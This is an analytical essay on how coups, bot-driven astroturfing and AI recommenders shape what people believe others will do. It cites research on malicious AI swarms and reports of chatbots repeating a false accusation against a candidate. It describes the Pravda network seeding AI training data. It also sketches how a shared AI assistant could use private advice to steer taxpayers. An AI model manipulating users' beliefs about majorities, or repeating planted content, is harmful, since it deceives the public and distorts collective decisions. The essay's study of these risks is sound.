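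Plotters therefore have to convince officers that most of the army has already joined, so that those officers join too and make it true. Singh calls this "making a fact", and it is why plotters rush to seize broadcasting stations. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, he said that plotters should use the broadcast to announce that they have already succeeded. An officer who hears a long speech about the government's crimes might be persuaded that the plotters are right, but he learns nothing about what the other officers will do.

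### Success rates and what they can prove

Singh collected 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He argued that generals have the best chance because they have the contacts and authority to make the result look settled. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar pattern in 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017, sorting plotters by whether they belonged to the political elite rather than by rank alone. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and other officers in 29 per cent.

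Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, objected that senior officers may simply control more force. But Singh points out that majors and colonels directly command the fighting units. Still, a general can give orders to colonels, so rank brings both force and credibility, and the success rates cannot separate their effects.

A more basic problem is that plotters choose when to act. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) argues that they act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects what they stand to gain and lose and is weak evidence about the regimes they attack. If they would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, they will act when their chance of success reaches one-half, which is close to the rate Singh found.

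The same reasoning could explain the gap between elite officers and the rest. An obscure captain has more to gain from power than a defence minister and less to lose, so he would accept worse odds. Plotters who always moved as soon as a coup was worth attempting would succeed 29 per cent of the time if their gain from success were about 2.4 times their loss from failure, and 76 per cent of the time if their loss were about 3.2 times their gain. Capozza's model still treats coups as a coordination problem within the elite, in which undecided officers hurry to join the side they think will win because the winners purge the losers. The model therefore does not contradict Singh's theory, but it undermines the success rates as evidence for it.

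In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) fitted a global game to data on coups to estimate separately how much participants would gain from overthrowing a regime and how hard it would be. They report that attempts have become rarer over time while the success rate has stayed fairly stable, as Capozza's argument would predict. But their model assumes that an attempt happens whenever the participants would benefit from success, so it leaves out how plotters judge their chances, which Capozza thinks decides when they move. It also assumes that coups are coordination games, so a good fit would not rule out other explanations. Baker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to the predictions of global games.

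### Turkey, 15–16 July 2016

The failed coup against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan shows how broadcasts can compete. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) reconstruct the night in detail in *Turkey*. Nobody surveyed the officers that night, so the last column of the table is an inference from what people could see and hear.

| Time | Event | What people could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 p.m. | Jets fly over Ankara and tanks block the bridges in Istanbul | Part of the army is moving, but nobody outside the plot knows how much of it |
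| About 11 p.m. | Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım calls it an insurrection live on a news channel | Officials and officers learn that the government is still working and will resist |
| During the night | Public television carries a statement from a "Peace at Home Council" | Viewers learn that the plotters hold the station, but not who they are |
| Just after midnight | Erdoğan appears by video call on CNN Türk and calls people into the squares | Supporters learn that he is free and that others have heard the same call |
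| Midnight to dawn | Mosques broadcast prayers and appeals over their loudspeakers | People know that their whole neighbourhood has heard |
| During the night | Opposition parties condemn the coup | Erdoğan's critics and undecided officers learn that the plotters have no political allies |

Erdoğan's party, the AKP, began mobilising its members before his call. In Mamak, a district of Ankara, its officials contacted 105,000 members by text message and social media within half an hour of meeting, and a crowd kept the tanks at the local base from leaving. In a later survey in Istanbul, 83 per cent of those who had gone out before Erdoğan spoke had voted for the AKP at the previous election, compared with 90 per cent of those who went out afterwards. His appearance seems to have brought out more of his own voters without broadening the crowd. Esen and Gumuscu argue that it also made his secular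 critics less likely to back the coup, because CNN Türk chose to give him airtime even though he had often attacked the media group that owned it.

By morning it was clear that most of the army had stayed out, and hundreds of soldiers surrendered. The dead included 173 civilians, 62 police officers and 5 soldiers who had opposed the coup. Esen and Gumuscu think the crowds may have persuaded many cautious officers not to join.

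Orbach sees the Turkish coup attempt as a problem for Singh's account, since the plotters seized a major television station and told the country they were in charge. Singh told On the Media that they had done it badly. A newsreader delivered their statement, and no officer put his name to it. A general who appears on television will probably be executed or imprisoned if he loses, so viewers can infer that he expects to win. The plotters also raided CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had spoken. Singh contrasted them with King Juan Carlos of Spain, who opposed a coup in 1981 by appearing on television in his military uniform with all his medals.

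The battle explanation also fits Turkey fairly well. War on the Rocks' *Turkey and the Case of the Magical Vanishing Coup* (2016) describes a tiny, confused force that made little attempt to seize the levers of power. The chief of the general staff refused to support it. In Istanbul alone, local authorities used about 6,000 trucks and earthmovers to block roads and other sites. A truck parked across a gate stops a tank regardless of who its crew expects to win.

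The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow is a better test because the stronger side lost. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that senior Soviet commanders supported the coup. The plotters also had far more force than the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, Yeltsin's side spread word that the plotters were feeble old men and that their soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, called off the attack on the parliament building at the last moment, and soon gave up.

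### Where coups are normal and where they are not

The law professor Kenneth Anderson wrote *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016) while the fighting in Turkey continued. He objected that game theory has to start from what a society regards as normal. He argued that a general on the radio means something quite different in a country used to bloodless coups than in a country like Chile, where Augusto Pinochet's 1973 coup broke with a long democratic history.

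Two cases that Orbach describes support Anderson. In February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand Japanese soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several leading politicians and commanders. The army's leaders were split, and some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito, whom most Japanese regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down, and nobody with influence could keep supporting it. In Germany in July 1944, the conspirators against Hitler assumed that soldiers would not follow them while he was alive. Even some of their supporters deserted when they learned that he had survived the bomb.

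This partly fits the coordination theory, because even a Japanese officer with no reverence for the emperor had to expect other officers to obey the emperor. But sincere belief can also change an officer's choice directly. If the officer in the earlier example valued the government's victory at 30 instead of 3, he would join the plotters only if he thought they were more than 77 per cent likely to win. In her review for The Strategy Bridge, Beth Rabinowitz makes a similar point about Ghana in 1967, where the plotters controlled the airwaves and confused the senior commanders, but loyal mid-level officers arrested them anyway.

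Custom also affects how believable a coup is. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* observes that where coups have worked before, soldiers and some civilians may come to see them as a possible or even decent way of doing politics. An officer there needs less evidence to believe that his colleagues will accept another coup. Anderson's objection limits the theory without refuting it, because customs and beliefs determine which announcements officers find credible, and expectations about other officers can then decide the outcome. Pinochet's success shows that a coup can work even where coups are not normal. Singh also counts a coup as successful after one week, so his theory does not have to explain how a new regime lasts, the stage at which Anderson thinks legitimacy matters most.

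### Two coups that never happened

If an announcement can help a coup succeed, a false announcement might start one. Two cases from 2025 suggest that reaching a large audience is not enough to start a coup.

In May 2025, reports of a coup in Ivory Coast spread across social media. The earliest popular post found by the BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup* (2025) came from Harouna Sawadogo, an activist in Burkina Faso with 200,000 TikTok followers. On 19 May he called on Ivorian soldiers to rise up. An hour later he posted a video announcing that a coup was under way, using footage of gunfire from the recent fighting between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. AI-generated reports then drew millions of views on YouTube. Dubawa's fact-check *Ivory Coast on fire* found that the soldiers celebrating in another clip were carrying Burkina Faso's flag. President Alassane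 Ouattara stayed in office.

On 9 December a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-made news report about a coup in France, in which reporters announced that a colonel seemed to have taken power. The video drew more than 12 million views. According to heise's *Fake news about coup*, an African head of state sent President Emmanuel Macron a worried message asking what was happening. Macron laughed at first, then asked Facebook to remove the video. The company refused, saying that it broke no rules. The boy deleted it himself after journalists contacted him. In an AFP interview carried by Arab News as *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025), he said he had mainly wanted to make money and had earned seven euros.

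The people these videos fooled had little influence over whether the two presidents stayed in power. A French officer could learn from his own barracks whether the army was moving, Parisians could check the streets themselves, and the worried head of state could ask Macron. In Abidjan, Ivory Coast's largest city, one resident told the BBC that she first heard of the supposed coup from friends abroad who wanted to know if she was safe.

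The videos also did not identify anyone for viewers who believed them to obey. An Ivorian soldier who thought the government had fallen would not have known whose orders to follow, and the French colonel was unnamed. The Turkish plotters were also anonymous, but they had tanks. However, neither video accompanied a real attempt to take power, so their failure is weak evidence about what a fake could do during one.

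### When a fake could matter

False claims have affected coups. Yeltsin's misinformation helped paralyse the plotters in Moscow. In Berlin in 1944, the conspirators' assurances that the whole army had joined them influenced many officers that afternoon, while nobody was sure whether Hitler was alive. In both cases there was a real contender for power, officers could not quickly check what they heard, and a few hours of doubt were enough to change what people did.

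A fake would be most dangerous in similar conditions. Plotters with some troops and a recognisable leader would have to be ready to act on it. The officers it targeted would have to be undecided and unable to reach their commanders, perhaps because the plotters had cut the telephone lines. Those officers would also need reason to think that other officers had seen and believed it, which is more likely if it appears on state television or the army's own network than in a personal feed. A faked pledge from the chief of staff would matter more than faked popular support, at least while plotters depend on officers rather than automated forces.

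Even then, the fake would work only if officers thought such videos were hard to fake. Suppose the officer who joins once he gives the coup a 52 per cent chance of success currently gives it 40 per cent, and then sees a video of the chief of staff supporting it. If he thinks such a video is three times as likely to appear when a coup is winning as when it is losing, his estimate rises to 67 per cent and he joins. If he thinks the plotters could produce one just as easily when losing, his estimate stays at 40 per cent and he does not join.

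The same suspicion could hurt a government that is telling the truth. Orbach expects each side in future coups to try to make the other's news look fake. If Turkey's plotters had convinced people that Erdoğan's video call was fake, the call might have reassured far fewer of his supporters. The plotters would have had more trouble discrediting the crowds outside the party offices, because anyone nearby could go and look.

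## Bots, astroturfing and manufactured majorities

A faked majority has to mislead a large part of the public about what everyone else thinks, often for months, whereas a faked coup announcement has to fool some undecided officers for a few hours. Operators fake majorities mainly through false accounts on social media. A social bot is an account run by software that posts and shares much as a person would. Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, is an organised campaign that its sponsors disguise as the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. The sponsors can use bots, paid people or both.

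### Changing minds and changing the apparent majority

A false account can try to change what its readers want, for instance by arguing that a tax is unjust. It can also change what they think other people want, by adding one more apparent opponent of the tax. Many operations do both. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that, before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Russian operators posted AI-made clips on X in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to attack Democrats, and used bots to inflate the view counts. The inflated counts made the clips look more popular than they were.

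A faked majority can silence opponents without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 200 people in a town post about a tax, 100 against it and 100 in favour. Thirty of the critics will post whatever happens, but the other 70 post only while critics write at least 40 per cent of the posts. An operator adds 60 fake supporters of the tax, which cuts the critics' share from 50 per cent to 38, and the 70 stop posting. They stay quiet even if the operator then deletes all the fakes, because critics are now only 23 per cent of the 130 real people still posting. Open debate and near-silence among critics are both equilibria here, and the operator has deliberately created pluralistic ignorance by using temporary fake accounts to move the town from one to the other.

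The number of fake accounts needed depends on how many people post, not on the size of the population. If 200 people post and are evenly divided, the operator needs 51 fake accounts. If only 20 people post, also evenly divided, six are enough.

Using fake accounts to start a tax revolt is harder than using them to prevent one. Suppose they convince 400 of the thousand taxpayers that most people are about to refuse. If those 400 refuse and officers fine 100 of them, the expected fine is 2.50, more than the tax of 2. Fake accounts can't be fined, so they don't lower the risk for real people. The operator has to persuade more than 500 real people to refuse at the first attempt, or those who do will regret it and trust the next apparent majority less. Faking a contented majority doesn't carry this risk, because everyone who believes in it pays and then sees others paying too. Where open refusal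 is dangerous, manufactured majorities should therefore be more useful to a government than to its opponents.

### Where the process can break down

For false accounts to change what real people do, several things have to go right:

1. The accounts have to survive. Platforms look for groups of accounts that post similar text at similar times, and remove them.
2. Real people have to see the posts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite research on the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. Just 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, though the agency also wanted to spread distrust.
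3. Readers have to take the accounts for separate people whose views matter to them. A thousand identical slogans look like one author, and a French voter may not care what appears to be popular in Texas.
4. Readers have to generalise from the posts to the public, even if their friends, their neighbours and the opinion polls suggest otherwise.
5. The apparent majority has to give them a reason to act differently. A critic who fears for her job may go quiet. A voter in a secret ballot pays no penalty for being in the minority, although she may take the majority's view as evidence, or stay at home because she thinks the result is settled.

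There is another reason to expect astroturfing to be better at silencing people than at mobilising them. A critic who believes the fake can fall silent on her own, but people will act together only if each also expects the others to have believed it.

### China's paid posters

The best-documented case of astroturfing used people rather than bots, and it mostly avoided contested questions. Journalists, scholars and Chinese internet users had long believed that the government paid a "50c party", named after a rumoured fee of 50 Chinese cents per post, to argue with its critics online. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, tested this belief with leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The emails, from 2013 and 2014, contained 43,757 posts for which the writers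 claimed credit.

In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. King and colleagues classed about 80 per cent of the whole collection as cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Government offices, including the tax bureau and the district court, wrote more than 99 per cent of the posts. King and colleagues found no sign of bots and no evidence that anyone was paid 50 cents.

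Assuming the rest of the country resembled Zhanggong and its province, they estimated that the government fabricated 448 million posts a year. About 212 million of these went to commercial sites, where they made up roughly one post in 178. That is far too few to look like a majority across the whole internet, but the posts came in bursts. On the day news broke of deadly riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office reported creating hundreds of posts about local economic development and the president's "China Dream". More than 18,000 appeared around Qingming, a festival when families visit graves and people have often protested.

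King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to distract people from anything that might bring a crowd onto the streets. They argue that theories of revolution should separate common knowledge of grievances, which the Chinese government largely tolerated, from common knowledge of collective action, which it worked hard to prevent. In the tax example, a ruler using this strategy would let people complain about the tax all year, but flood their feeds with patriotic songs once someone proposed a month to stop paying. The complaints help him, since they show him which local officials are doing badly.

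The evidence about what the posts contained is strong, at least for Zhanggong. King and colleagues inferred the posts' purpose from their timing and from instructions to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events", but did not measure whether readers were distracted. They also allow that other bodies, such as the security services, may have run different kinds of operations.

### What an AI swarm would add

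More than 200 offices in Zhanggong helped write its posts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, writing in *Science* in January 2026, expect AI to remove most of this labour. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

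These abilities would help with several of the weak points above. Agents that each write differently and post at irregular hours are harder to detect than bots that copy and paste. An account that has chatted about football for a year looks like a real person's. A swarm could also test thousands of messages and keep the ones that reach the most readers.

The main danger the article describes is "synthetic consensus". Agents could plant the same opinion in communities that normally disagree, and like one another's posts, so that a reader sees apparently independent people on both sides of politics reaching the same view. Agents could also tell each community a different story, to make agreement between them look impossible. This might be more useful to a ruler, because groups that see each other as hostile will not try to resist together.

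Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional on how platforms rank posts, sell advertising and moderate content. Their article is a forecast by 22 researchers, several of whom study online manipulation, and it does not report a swarm in operation.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale anywhere. It describes four levels of automation. At the lowest, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct a set of invented personas. At the third, agents adjust their messages and targets with less supervision. At the highest, which is still speculative, agents revise the campaign's goals themselves.

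The study applies this to Ethiopia and Mali. In Ethiopia, much of the organisation needed already exists and consists largely of people. Research cited in the study describes a "media army" organised by the government, in which paid activists, influencers and supporters abroad post coordinated messages. Pro-government accounts and former officials have also spread AI-generated images and music promoting Ethiopia's claim to a port on the Red Sea. AI could make this work cheaper and faster without replacing the people who do it.

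The argument about Mali is mostly a forecast. A survey of Malian Twitter counted 56,505 accounts, in a country of more than 20 million people. As in the town of 200 posters, such a small online public should be easy to outnumber. Most Malians would never see the fake accounts directly, since only 36 per cent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025 and radio was still the most widely used source of news. But journalists and politicians are online, and might report a false majority on the radio as public opinion. AI models also write less well in many African languages than in English, so operators will still need local people, although automated detection is weaker in those languages too.

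### What operators did in 2025 and 2026

The publicly documented operations of these two years are mostly at the lower levels. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that all three countries were using tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda campaigns. In mid-October it was still unclear whether they were using those methods on the midterms. Someone used AI to make the Russian clips of film stars and bots to make them look popular. The inflated counts are not evidence of influence, because they were meant to hide how few real people had watched.

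AI assistants can also spread false claims. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the false accusations. The video targeted one candidate, but false claims about majority opinion could spread the same way. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. A model trained on thousands of planted comments might report their view when a user asks what most people think.

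Fake and real support are harder to tell apart in Burkina Faso and Sudan. New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* examined AI-made videos that glorify Ibrahim Traoré, the army captain who took power in Burkina Faso in 2022, and two rival generals in Sudan. In some of the videos of Traoré, imitations of Beyoncé and R. Kelly sing or pray for him. The 100 most popular TikTok videos in the sample together had 144 million views. Some of the videos belong to organised propaganda campaigns, while others come from admirers or people hoping to earn money.

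Many viewers know that the videos are fake. One wrote under an invented speech, "If this is AI, then let AI lead us." If a real person wrote that, the video prompted a genuine expression of support without fooling them. But Bilal Tairou, a fact-checker, told New Lines Magazine that Traoré's popularity was shallower than it seemed and that social media had made "a small message look louder than it is". A view count can't show how much support he has, because it includes admirers, sceptics, foreigners and possibly bots.

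### Do people conform to artificial majorities?

In Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, 127 people in Britain and the United States discussed one factual topic and one about values with three AI agents in a group chat. In one condition all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout, in another only one did, and in the third one agent disagreed at first and the other two later adopted its view.

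On factual questions, people who faced three opposing agents from the start changed their opinions fastest and furthest. They moved about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more than people whose agents changed sides gradually. A single opposing agent had the least effect. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The measure counts movement in either direction, and some participants became more committed to their original views, especially when the agents seemed scripted or appeared to be working together.

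The experiment did not test people's expectations of each other, but these concern questions of fact, such as whether the neighbours will pay a tax, rather than questions of value, such as whether the tax is just. If the pattern carries over to coordination, a fake crowd would change these expectations more easily than people's principles.

Agreement among the voices may matter more than their number. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions with advice from one, three or five AI systems, each of which was right 70 per cent of the time. People were not consistently more willing to change their answers when they had more advisers. They were much more willing when the advisers agreed:

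| What people were predicting | Switched when all three AIs disagreed with them | Switched when two of the three did |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone earned over $50,000 | 84% | 44% |
| Whether a defendant would reoffend | 56% | 28% |
| Whether someone wanted a second date | 63% | 35% |

Participants whose first answer about income was right kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60 per cent when one AI dissented from the wrong answer. Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomise when the AIs agreed, so part of the difference may be because the unanimous cases were clearer. Still, the result suggests an operator might gain more by silencing the last visible critic than by doubling the number of fake accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect swarms to be good at silencing critics too, by harassing individuals until they leave public life.

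A single AI can influence people without posing as a crowd. In Russia, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put moral dilemmas to 165 people. Some heard six actors on a video call all give answers that most people reject. Others heard the same answers from recordings they believed were an AI. On a scale where lower scores mean more conformity, scores were 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the supposed AI when it gave reasons, and 1.56 when it did not. The supposed AI's reasons gave it nearly as much influence as six actors who offered none, but they worked by changing what listeners thought was right.

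A listener who pretends to be won over can also help persuade others. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan talk about healthy eating with an AI that was trying to persuade them. People's attitudes changed more when a second AI joined as a fellow listener and was won over halfway through, and less when it stayed unconvinced.

In most of these experiments, people knew that the voices were artificial, and nobody risked punishment for disagreeing. The experiments show that people sometimes treat agreement among machines as evidence, but not what happens when people mistake the machines for fellow citizens. That mistake could have a stronger effect, because people would also use the apparent agreement to judge what they can safely say.

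### The Reddit experiment

Field evidence is scarcer and less dramatic. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave small public awards to users of the discussion site Reddit between April 2025 and January 2026. Half the award messages came from an account that looked human and half from one that called itself a bot. The messages praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the user had won a lottery. A control group received nothing.

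Across 2,442 observations, the awards did not make people post more, whether they came from the bot or the apparent human. Lottery awards from the bot made people post less over the next 12 hours. Users were more likely to write back to the apparent human than to the bot, so they had noticed the difference. Oda and colleagues caution that the sample may have been too small to detect weak effects and that Reddit had recently changed its award system. An earlier experiment on Reddit found that anonymous awards did increase activity.

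The experiment tested awards, not faked majorities. A badge from one stranger is almost no evidence of what most people think, and the researchers avoided political forums. The null result is a reason not to assume that any easily produced social signal from a bot will change behaviour, but it does not show how people would respond to a few hundred apparent neighbours with the same opinion.

### When real crowds look fake

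Once people know that crowds can be faked, they may stop believing in real ones. Suppose a taxpayer thinks the others are equally likely to all refuse to pay or all pay. The chance that a large crowd will announce a refusal online beforehand is 90 per cent if the others are going to refuse and 5 per cent if they are going to pay. When she sees such a crowd, her estimate that the others will refuse rises from 50 to 95 per cent, which is above the 89 per cent she needs, so she refuses too.

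Now suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that somebody will fake a crowd whenever no genuine one appears. Seeing the same crowd then raises her estimate only to 79 per cent, so she pays. She would pay at any suspicion above one in fifteen, even if this crowd were real and nobody had ever posted a fake.

A ruler in this position benefits when people merely suspect that bots are at work, at least while his penalties are harsh. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that some bot operators may welcome being exposed by investigators, because exposure spreads doubt about everyone else. According to *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026), Kremlin operations use AI to stoke mistrust of Western elections, which depend on losers believing that the other side's voters exist.

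People are also bad at identifying paid posters. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party. About 65 per cent of these posts argued about politics or taunted foreign countries, which the real paid posters almost never did. The accused included a former chief economist of the World Bank, a comedian and a blogger known for criticising the government. The accusers mostly identified sincere people with strong opinions and missed the paid posters, whose posts were too bland to arouse suspicion.

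How far people already discount genuine political crowds is uncertain. Oda and colleagues speculate that their awards had so little effect because AI and aggressive monetisation might have made internet users more cynical, but they did not measure cynicism. If distrust does grow, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect people to rely more on follower counts, verification badges and famous names, or to move into private groups. These responses would be of little use to large numbers of strangers who need to see how many they are.

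### Labels and proof of personhood

One remedy is to label automated accounts, which should work better against false majorities than against persuasion. A reader may still follow an AI's argument when she knows its source, as the people in Russia did, but she has no reason to count a labelled bot as another person who holds that view. Honest operators can label their own bots, but platforms have to guess which other accounts are automated. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would mark or hide posts likely to come from a bot swarm.

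A bot detector could do more harm than good if it mistakes real people for bots. In the town with 60 fake supporters of the tax, a detector that removes 50 of them raises the critics' share from 38 per cent to 48, and the cautious critics go on posting. But genuine protest can look like a bot campaign, because it also comes in sudden bursts of similar messages. If the detector also hides 40 of the 100 critics by mistake, their share falls to 35 per cent, below the 38 per cent they had with no detector. Whoever runs a swarm could cause such mistakes deliberately by using it to report opponents as bots.

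Proof of personhood takes the opposite approach by requiring each account holder to show that they are a distinct human being, ideally without revealing who they are. This would make it much harder for one operator to run ten thousand accounts, but it would not have stopped the officials in Zhanggong, who were real people, and would do little about Ethiopia's media army. Verified users can also sell their accounts or lose them to hackers, and millions of people have no identity documents.

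Verifying users' identities is most dangerous in the countries where false majorities matter most. The study of Mali and Ethiopia by Schroeder and colleagues cites opponents of the Egyptian government who tried to avoid being traced by using accounts without personal details and deleting their calls to protest. A government that controlled the register of verified people could identify such opponents. Both groups of researchers therefore want systems that verify people but let them post under another name. Schroeder and colleagues also want strong legal protection against unmasking them, though this would do little where the courts obey the ruler.

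Platforms also have mixed motives, because false accounts raise the activity figures they use to sell advertising. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest leaving artificial activity out of rankings and payments, and publishing audited figures for bot traffic. Governments can punish a platform that acts alone. When Facebook suspended accounts linked to Uganda's government during the 2021 election, the authorities blocked Facebook, so the opposition's real supporters lost access too.

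## Recommenders and assistants as correlation devices

A company can coordinate real people without creating fake ones. A platform can choose who sees each genuine post, and an AI assistant can advise millions of users on the same decision. In both cases, one source shapes many choices that look independent. Game theorists have studied such arrangements since 1974, when Robert Aumann introduced what is now called correlated equilibrium.

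### Traffic lights and the game of chicken

Two drivers approach a crossing with a traffic light. Each would like to go first but would much rather wait than crash. The driver with the green light expects the other to stop, so going is her best choice. The driver with the red light expects cross traffic, so he stops. The light works because each driver expects the other to follow it, even though it can't physically stop a car or make either driver less eager to go first.

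In general, a correlation device draws a combination of actions, one for each player, and tells each player only their own part. The players know the odds of each combination. These odds form a correlated equilibrium if every player does at least as well by following the advice as by ignoring it, provided the others follow theirs. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrated this with the game of chicken, in which two players can each yield or dare. Ann's payoff comes first in each pair:

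| | Ben yields | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ann yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a device, the game has two equilibria in which one player dares and the other yields. In a third, each player yields with probability two-thirds and gets 4.67 on average.

Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than (0, 0) with equal probability, and privately tells Ann and Ben what to do.

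1. If the mediator tells Ann to dare, she knows that Ben's advice is to yield. She gets 7 by daring and would get 6 by yielding, so she dares.
2. If the mediator tells her to yield, Ben's advice is equally likely to be yield or dare. Yielding gives her 4 on average (half of 6 plus 2), and daring would give her 3.5 (half of 7 plus 0), so she yields.

Ben reasons the same way. Each gets 5 on average, the mean of 6, 7 and 2, which is more than either gets in the third equilibrium. The advice has to be private, because if Ann learned that the mediator had told both of them to yield, she would dare and get 7.

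A mediator who told both players always to yield would fail for the same reason. Changing the odds of each recommendation can raise the average payoff to 5.25 each, but not to 6. Aumann noted that in a prisoner's dilemma a player does better by defecting whatever the advice, so no device can bring about cooperation. A device can change behaviour without force and without changing what anyone wants, but only through advice that people find worth following.

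Aumann also proved that people's choices will form a correlated equilibrium, even without a mediator, if they start from the same beliefs and it is common knowledge that each makes the best choice given what they know. Anything that gives people related information, including a news feed, can then replace the mediator.

### Advice that the taxpayers would follow

Suppose all thousand taxpayers in the tax example use the same assistant. Each month, it has a one-in-five chance of advising everyone to refuse to pay. Otherwise, it advises 400 people, chosen at random, to refuse and the other 600 to pay. The taxpayers know these odds, but each sees only her own advice.

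A taxpayer advised to refuse can't tell which kind of month it is. There is a 38 per cent chance that everyone has the same advice, which makes her expected fine 1, and a 62 per cent chance that only 400 do, which makes it 2.50. Overall, her expected fine is 1.92, slightly less than the tax, so she refuses. A taxpayer advised to pay knows that only 400 others are refusing, so she pays. In four months out of five, the assistant gets 400 people to refuse who would all have paid if they had known how few they were.

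No advice would make refusing worthwhile if the ruler could fine more than 200 people, or make paying worthwhile if he raised the tax to 11 and left the fine at 10. Because a taxpayer can always pay 2, no scheme that she understands and chooses to follow can cost her more than 2 on average.

An operator can stay within these limits without knowing people's preferences in advance. In *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium*, Fang, Deshwal and Yu (2025) considered a coordinator, such as a routing app, that repeatedly proposes a pattern of routes, asks drivers how much they would gain by ignoring it, and adjusts the pattern to reduce those gains. They tested the method on simulated traffic. An assistant could learn something similar from the suggestions its users reject.

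### A platform that only chooses who sees each post

A social media platform that can't tell users what to do has less control than Aumann's mediator. In *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026), Chitiva and Hernández examine a platform that only chooses which users see which posts and can't write, edit or recommend anything.

Each user in the model decides how actively to take part in something, such as a political campaign. She wants her level of activity to suit her own leanings and the general mood, which is the sum of everyone's posts. She also wants it to be close to the levels others choose. Some users are eager by nature and others reluctant, and their posts usually reflect this. The platform knows which users are eager, but not what they will post.

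Users want to match each other, and they can see how many people each post reaches. They discount an enthusiastic post with few readers because most other users will not be reacting to it. If users care equally about suiting themselves and matching others, they give full weight to a post that everyone sees, about two-thirds weight to one that half of them see, and about half weight to one that hardly anyone sees. They give the remaining weight to what they would have expected an average post to say. A wide audience therefore makes a post more influential even for a reader who would have seen it anyway.

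The platform can maximize total activity by showing the eager users' posts to everyone and the reluctant users' posts to nobody else. Doing the reverse minimizes it. Chitiva and Hernández illustrate the model with four users, two of each kind. By their formula, total activity is 10 if everyone sees everything, and the platform can vary it in steps between about 7.8 and about 12.2 without altering any posts.

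Total activity depends only on how many readers each post has, not on who they are. The four users can be connected in 4,096 ways, which produce only 55 different totals. A regulator could therefore ask a platform to rearrange its audiences without affecting the total the platform is aiming for. In one example, Chitiva and Hernández give a reluctant user's post one extra reader, which has the same effect on total activity whoever the reader is. Users' actions become up to 6.7 per cent less spread out if that reader is eager, but 13.7 per cent more spread out if the reader is the other reluctant user.

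### Why showing everything may not be best

In Chitiva and Hernández's model, fixing a manipulative feed by showing everyone everything does not always serve users best. In one example, three eager and three reluctant users are all slightly better off when each group sees only the other group's posts. Users treat what they see as a fair sample, so the two groups' behaviour becomes more alike. They judge the general mood less accurately, but they gain more from behaving more alike than they lose from this.

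In a less appealing example, with five eager users and one reluctant one, hiding the reluctant user's posts raises the total welfare of the six, but the five each gain 0.17 while the sixth loses 0.71. The eager users had been holding back because they expected about half of the others to be reluctant, and hiding the discouraging posts offsets this mistake. The gain disappears if one judges the policy before knowing how many users of each kind there will be. Showing each group the other's posts can still produce a gain when judged this way, but the gain is small and occurs only under a narrow range of assumptions.

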